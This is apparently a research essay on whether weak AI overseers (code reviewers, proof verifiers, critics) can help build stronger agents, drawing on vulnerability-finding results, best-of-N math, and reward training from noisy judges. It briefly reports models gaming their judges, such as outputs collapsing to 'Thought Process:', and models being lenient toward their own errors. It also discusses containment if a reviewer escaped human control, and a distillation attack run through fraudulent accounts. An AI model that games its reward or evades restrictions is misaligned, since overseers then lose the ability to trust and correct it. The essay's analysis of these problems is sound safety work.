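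The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos. Alternatively, code this heavily audited may have few flaws left, in which case even a much better searcher would find little.

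Finding flaws and exploiting them can improve at very different rates even if both skills come from the same general ability. If general progress raises a model's success rate at each step from 60% to 90%, its chance of completing a ten-step exploit rises from 0.6% to 35%, while its chance of finding a flaw, if that takes only one such step, rises by half.

If that's what happened, a model that is good at finding flaws can remain poor at exploiting them only for a while. In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and a month later it announced Mythos.

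### Removing security material from training

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's attacking skill by removing security material from its training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding material. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the model's predecessor had scored 33%.

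The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this cancelled only about a sixth of a 57.5-point rise in success rate. Percentage points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, so log-odds may give a fairer comparison. By that measure, the removal cancelled about 27% of the rise. Either way, most of the improvement remained. The obvious explanation is that general skill at coding, reasoning and long tasks accounts for most of the hacking skill, as Anthropic says it did for Mythos.

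The two versions of K3.1 Pro provide a reasonable controlled comparison for the effect of the removal, but the comparison with the predecessor is uncontrolled because Moonshot could have changed many things between the two models. The filter may also have missed a lot. The News International describes the removal as covering reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage that comes after a model's first broad training. If that first stage still included ordinary web pages about security, the model had plenty of material to learn from.

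Moonshot would need four models to separate these explanations, covering the old and new training methods, each with and without security material. If the new methods still produced a much better hacker when neither model had seen security material, general skill would be the best explanation. If most of the difference disappeared, the 81% would probably be due in large part to material that the filter had missed.

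Testing flaw-finding and exploitation separately would matter even more for oversight. Moonshot's score combines them, so the drop could mean that the model became a worse attacker but remained a good reviewer, or that it became worse at both. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, so it would be useful to know how much further training it would take to restore the lost skill, as researchers have measured for biology knowledge filtered out of training data.

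An outside assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), supports the low starting point. The predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 32% on the Chrome flaws, with no full takeovers. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. These tests differ from Moonshot's, so the closeness of 32% and 33% is probably a coincidence.

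Anthropic made a similar attempt with Claude Opus 4.7. According to ITPro, the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity skills during training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model better than Opus 4.6 overall but about equal to it in cybersecurity. This suggests that a developer can improve a model's general capability without the usual gain in hacking skill, at least over one modest upgrade. However, Opus 4.7 may still have improved at some hacking tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested models on twelve recently exploited smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency, and only Opus 4.7 and Mythos succeeded on one of the twelve.

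### A model trained to review code

OpenAI's code reviewer comes closer to what Steinhardt has in mind, because OpenAI trained it specifically to find flaws. Trębacz and colleagues describe code review as a separate task within the training of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In a talk, Trębacz credited the reviewer's higher precision to this training combined with the rest of the Codex training.

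That combination makes it impossible to tell what the review training did by itself. OpenAI could find out by training a copy of Codex without the review task, then comparing how well the two models write code and exploit flaws. Trębacz and colleagues report no such comparison. They measured what mattered for a product, such as how often comments were wrong and how often programmers acted on them.

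The history of these reviewers partly supports the view that good oversight needs general skill. Trębacz and colleagues consider CriticGPT, the specialist that McAleese and colleagues trained, unsuitable for practical use because it was designed for simpler tasks. The reasoning and tools that distinguish its successor would also help a model write software.

On the other hand, reviewing seems to take much less work than writing. Trębacz and colleagues limited how many tokens the reviewer could use and tested it on serious bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer still caught a large share of them with a small fraction of the tokens used by the model that wrote the code. Raising the limit mostly reduced false alarms. The test leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer missed, so it may understate how many tokens a reviewer needs to find the hardest ones.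 Lowering the limit also hurt the reviewer more on code written by Codex than on code written by people. That is a bad sign for oversight of AI, and it may reflect the leniency towards their own mistakes that Lu and colleagues found in other models.

### Whether a reviewer needs to be able to attack

People who hope to train overseers separately can reply that a reviewer only has to report flaws to somebody who can fix them, not exploit them. Opus 4.6, for example, found serious vulnerabilities in nearly everything Anthropic pointed it at, including the Linux kernel, but almost never developed an exploit by itself. Carlini and colleagues advise organisations without access to Mythos to start using models like Opus 4.6 immediately, and think many would find hundreds of vulnerabilities.

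But skill at exploiting flaws does make a reviewer better. Epoch AI thinks Mythos raises fewer false alarms partly because it can check a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tried Mythos, noted that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. Mythos is also good at judging severity, and human experts who reviewed 198 of its reports agreed exactly with its rating on 89% of them.

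False alarms can use up a lot of skilled people's time. If one report in five is correct, as with curl, and each takes half an hour to check, people spend 2.5 hours for every real flaw, compared with about 33 minutes if nine in ten are correct. Half an hour may be too low an estimate. Trębacz recalls sometimes dismissing one of the reviewer's comments as wrong, then finding after an hour's investigation that it was right.

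For many vulnerabilities, though, a reviewer can confirm a report without building a working attack. The reviewer supplies an input that triggers the flaw, and an ordinary testing tool detects that something went wrong. All the models that Cheng and colleagues tested could trigger flaws they had been told about, even the models that couldn't exploit them. A reviewer with that skill could prove that a flaw was real and leave people to work out how serious it was.

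A reviewer that can find flaws but not exploit them can still help an attacker who has the skill to exploit them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone who wants to patch it or break in. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as "dual use" and developing exploits as "high risk dual use", according to hugobowne's *Section 3*, a set of notes on the documentation for Mythos. In October 2026, China's government proposed restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities, The Indian Express reports. A reviewer's weakness at exploiting flaws therefore limits what it could do if it escaped human control much more than it limits what a malicious user could do with it.

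Opus 4.6 was also one of the most capable general models of its time, so its weakness at exploits doesn't make it safe in other respects. A small model with the same record of finding real flaws in Firefox would be much better evidence for a separate oversight skill. The closest evidence so far is a claim, cited by Epoch AI, from the security company AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to show what Mythos could do. But recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it, especially if someone has already picked out the relevant code.

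## Can a weak overseer be used to make a stronger agent?

An overseer that remains a weak agent could help developers build a stronger one, just as a reviewer who finds flaws can help a skilled attacker. Developers can have the overseer choose among another model's answers, or train that model on the overseer's verdicts. If this helps them build a stronger agent, "no help to builders" would be false even if "no gain" and "below danger" were true.

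### Choosing among many answers

In selection, often called best-of-N, a model writes N answers to a problem, a judge accepts or rejects each one, and the system submits one that the judge accepted. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being right, at least one of 16 answers will be right about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8^16). A perfect judge would therefore raise accuracy from 20% to about 97%, even if it couldn't write a correct answer itself.

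Real judges accept some wrong answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for what this costs. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the system submits a random accepted answer, it succeeds with probability

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = t × p and s = a + f × (1 − p)

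Here s is the chance that the judge accepts a given answer, and a is the chance that the answer is both accepted and right. The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that the judge accepts anything at all. With p at 20% and a judge that accepts every right answer, the formula gives these success rates:

| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
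|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 58% | 94% | 96% |
| 10% | 52% | 71% | 71% |
| 25% | 44% | 50% | 50% |

Accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting right ones. Because four-fifths of the answers are wrong, a judge that accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers lets through 8 wrong ones for every 20 right ones, and no number of attempts will lift the success rate above 71%. A judge that rejected every wrong answer and half of the right ones would reach 81% with 16 attempts and would approach 100% with more.

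Assuming that attempts are independent overestimates how often at least one is right, because some problems are much harder than others. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from one maths benchmark 27% of the time. If its attempts were independent, ten of them would include a right answer 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A judge can only select from the answers the model produces, so selection mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

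That can still be worth a great deal. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had GPT-3 models write 100 solutions to each school maths problem and trained a verifier to estimate the chance that each was correct. Submitting the highest-scoring solution helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, so the judge can be the weaker partner. (A model can also be its own judge, as Wang and colleagues' image model was when it chose among its own answers.)

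Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often relied on fairly crude signs of a bad solution. With a six-billion-parameter verifier, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse. This is probably because a wider search turns up more wrong solutions that the verifier happens to score highly, and the system submits the solution with the top score.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that an imperfect judge limits how much weak models can gain from repeated attempts. Models wrote programs that were judged by a coding benchmark's ordinary tests, and a much more thorough set of tests determined which programs were correct. Several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many programs they wrote, because too many of the programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong. When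 a wrong program did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing power was free.

A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass are more trustworthy when they come from stronger models. The two findings are compatible because strong models write few wrong programs to begin with. If a model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its mistakes, only about 3% of the accepted programs are wrong. But the tests contribute less to that reliability than they would with a weaker model, and the same would be true of a weak overseer paired with a strong agent.

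### Using verdicts as rewards

Selecting among N attempts leaves the model unchanged, so it has to generate N attempts every time. Reinforcement learning can make the improvement permanent by using the judge's verdict on each attempt as the reward.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the judge's mistakes with two rates, one for wrong answers it rewards and one for right answers it doesn't. *Checking the Checkers* explains that if these mistakes are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

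J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.5, so training pushes the model in the right direction at half strength. A mediocre judge can therefore still train a model quite well. *Checking the Checkers* surveys an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. Its score rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every reward was accurate. With half of the rewards reversed it learned nothing, which suggests that the gain came from the verdicts rather than from an effect that random rewards can also produce. Other models tolerate fewer reversed rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

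A judge's mistakes are much worse when the model being trained can learn to trigger them than when they are random. Some language models used as judges will approve an answer that consists of a single colon. In one case, a model learned that its judge rewarded a certain kind of opening, and 94% of its outputs became just "Thought Process:". A judge used for selection scores perhaps a hundred answers per problem. In training it scores vastly more, and the model is steered towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts, so a judge that is good enough for selection may fail as a reward. Weaker judges also seem to limit how well the trained model can perform. A model trained on the verdicts of a four-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.70, against 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

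The most direct evidence about agents comes from Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*. Their agent operated a computer by clicking and typing. The judge was Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model with no special training for the job. It saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and answered whether the agent had completed the task. They measured how often the judge was wrong on a separate set of tasks with human labels, then adjusted the reward:

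adjusted reward = (verdict − share of failures accepted) / J

If the judge accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, J is 0.7. An accepted attempt then gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. These rewards average 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 43.2% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 44.2% |
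| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 20.3% |

With the raw verdicts as the reward, the average gain was about 7.5 points instead of 12.6. The judge only had to recognise the result of each task, for example that a file was now in the right folder. It never took an action and didn't need to be able to complete the tasks itself. This is good evidence that a model with little agentic ability can make another model a better agent, at least on tasks where success is visible at the end.

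### A proof checker that trained a proof writer

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so rewarding good proofs requires a judge that can read them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge, called a verifier, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier read each proof, listed its problems and gave a score. It earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

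A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof a low score for invented reasons. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real, and added its rating to the verifier's reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the researchers had used the same rating model to train the verifier.

The proof writer then trained on 17,503 contest problems. Its reward came mainly from the verifier's score, and most of the rest came from assessing its own proof honestly. Without this training, the writer tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

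As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to spot. The researchers ran the verifier on each new proof many times, used further checks to confirm the problems it flagged, and trained the verifier on the results. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human labels.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Selection also contributed to these results. For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

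The proof writer started from this verifier's weights, and in the final system one model did both jobs. The verifier was therefore not a weak overseer, and the result doesn't show that a weak judge can train a strong mathematician. It does show that a trained judge can supply a reward for work that no simple program can check. Reinforcement learning has brought its largest gains in areas with automatic checks, so a good overseer for some other kind of work could bring similar gains there.

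It also matters that Shao and colleagues kept improving the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the models it judged got stronger. Even if the judge never rejected a right answer, J would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17, leaving a quarter of the original signal. A developer who deliberately kept an overseer weak would probably get less and less training signal from it as the agent improved.

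### Learning from critiques

A critique gives a model more information than a verdict because it can indicate what to fix. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) builds on the observation that a model finds errors much more easily when it can see a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan had Qwen3-8B criticise answers while seeing the solution, then trained a copy to give the same feedback without seeing it.

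Another copy of Qwen3-8B answered science questions and revised its answers for up to 20 rounds using feedback from a trained critic. On the hardest questions, its accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0%. Feedback from an untrained critic raised it only to 2.1%. A model about 30 times larger scored 8.0%, although it doesn't seem to have had the same chance to revise.

Smaller critics helped too, and training can make up for much of their disadvantage in size. On hard maths problems, the solver reached 27.4% with a trained critic of its own size and 26.4% with a trained critic half that size. With a trained 1.7-billion-parameter critic, it reached 21.7%, about the same as with an untrained full-size critic.

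Wu and Raghunathan also trained the solver while it received this feedback, after ordinary training on the same problems had stopped improving it. Its accuracy on first attempts, with no critic present, rose from 23.7% to 31.2%, while more ordinary training added nothing. But when the solver criticised its own work during training, it still reached 29.8%, so about four-fifths of the gain came from practice at revising and only a fifth from the trained critic. The critic only gave advice between attempts, and the solver was rewarded for matching a known correct answer.

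Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested critics that were clearly weaker than the models they advised. On 60 contest maths problems, a critic that solved 40% by itself raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems. On an instruction-following test, a 14-billion-parameter model got at least one of 16 answers right for 77.8% of the prompts. This rose to 90.8% when the model revised each answer after a critique from a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

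Much of that second gain may come simply from revising. When the researchers reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, the model still reached 88.0%. They don't report how it did when it revised without a critique. On graduate-level science questions, however, bad critiques removed the whole benefit, so the critic's advice seems to have mattered there.

They next trained the stronger model to answer as if it had already read the critique. To avoid training it on bad advice, they kept a critique only if it passed a separate relevance check and the revised answer was correct. This filter requires the correct answers. Suppose a critic's advice is useless, but the model reaches the right answer by chance in one revision out of ten. The filter would keep that tenth of the critiques, and training on them could still improve the model because they were selected using the answer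 key.

The model's score on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. Its score on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The experiment shows that a weak critic can be useful to people who already have the answers. It is much weaker evidence that such a critic would help on tasks nobody can check, where it would have to work without the filter.

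### Whether developers could prevent this

People who favour specialised overseers can reply that most of an overseer's findings would make poor rewards. Knowing that a neuron fires on words about deadlines, or that a model sandbags on biology tasks, doesn't help anyone decide whether a proof is valid. An overseer trained only on such questions would be of little use to a developer who wanted a model that was better at maths or software engineering.

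This reply holds for neurons, but it excludes much of the oversight that people most want. Verdicts on proofs, code and plans are useful both as oversight and as rewards because they separate good work from bad. Even answers to questions about a model's motives can be useful to builders. Transluce wants its overseer to tell whether a model is trying to solve a task or exploiting a fault in the reward. Suppose a set of tests accepts 10% of wrong programs, and an overseer catches 90% of those as cheating. Together they accept only 1% of wrong programs, which in the earlier example raises success with 16 attempts from 71% to 94%. The overseer would help even more in training, where exploitable mistakes do the most damage.

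Developers could also restrict access to the overseer, but this would remove one of the approach's main attractions, since Steinhardt hopes that specialised overseers will let many more groups take part in safety work. Restrictions can be evaded, too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China, and had it grade answers as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges, some of them for other purposes. At 16 answers per problem, 150,000 verdicts would cover about 9,400 problems, so usage limits could slow such a project without stopping it. Restrictions on outsiders do not affect a company that owns both the overseer and the agent, as OpenAI does with its code reviewer.

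Developers could also agree to use an overseer only for audits and never as a reward. An audit at the end of training provides very little signal. If a company trained 16 versions of a model and released the one with the best audit, it would be doing best-of-N with whole models, but the choice would carry at most four bits. A training run that uses the overseer as a reward gets one bit from every verdict and may need millions of verdicts. Selecting by audit would also favour models with fewer detected flaws, which aren't necessarily the most capable ones.

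Developers would still need another way to fix what the audit found. One reader of Steinhardt's essay suggested using overseers to find faults in training tasks, which developers could then repair. This avoids training a model directly against the overseer, but the next agent trained on the repaired tasks will probably be more capable because they no longer reward cheating.
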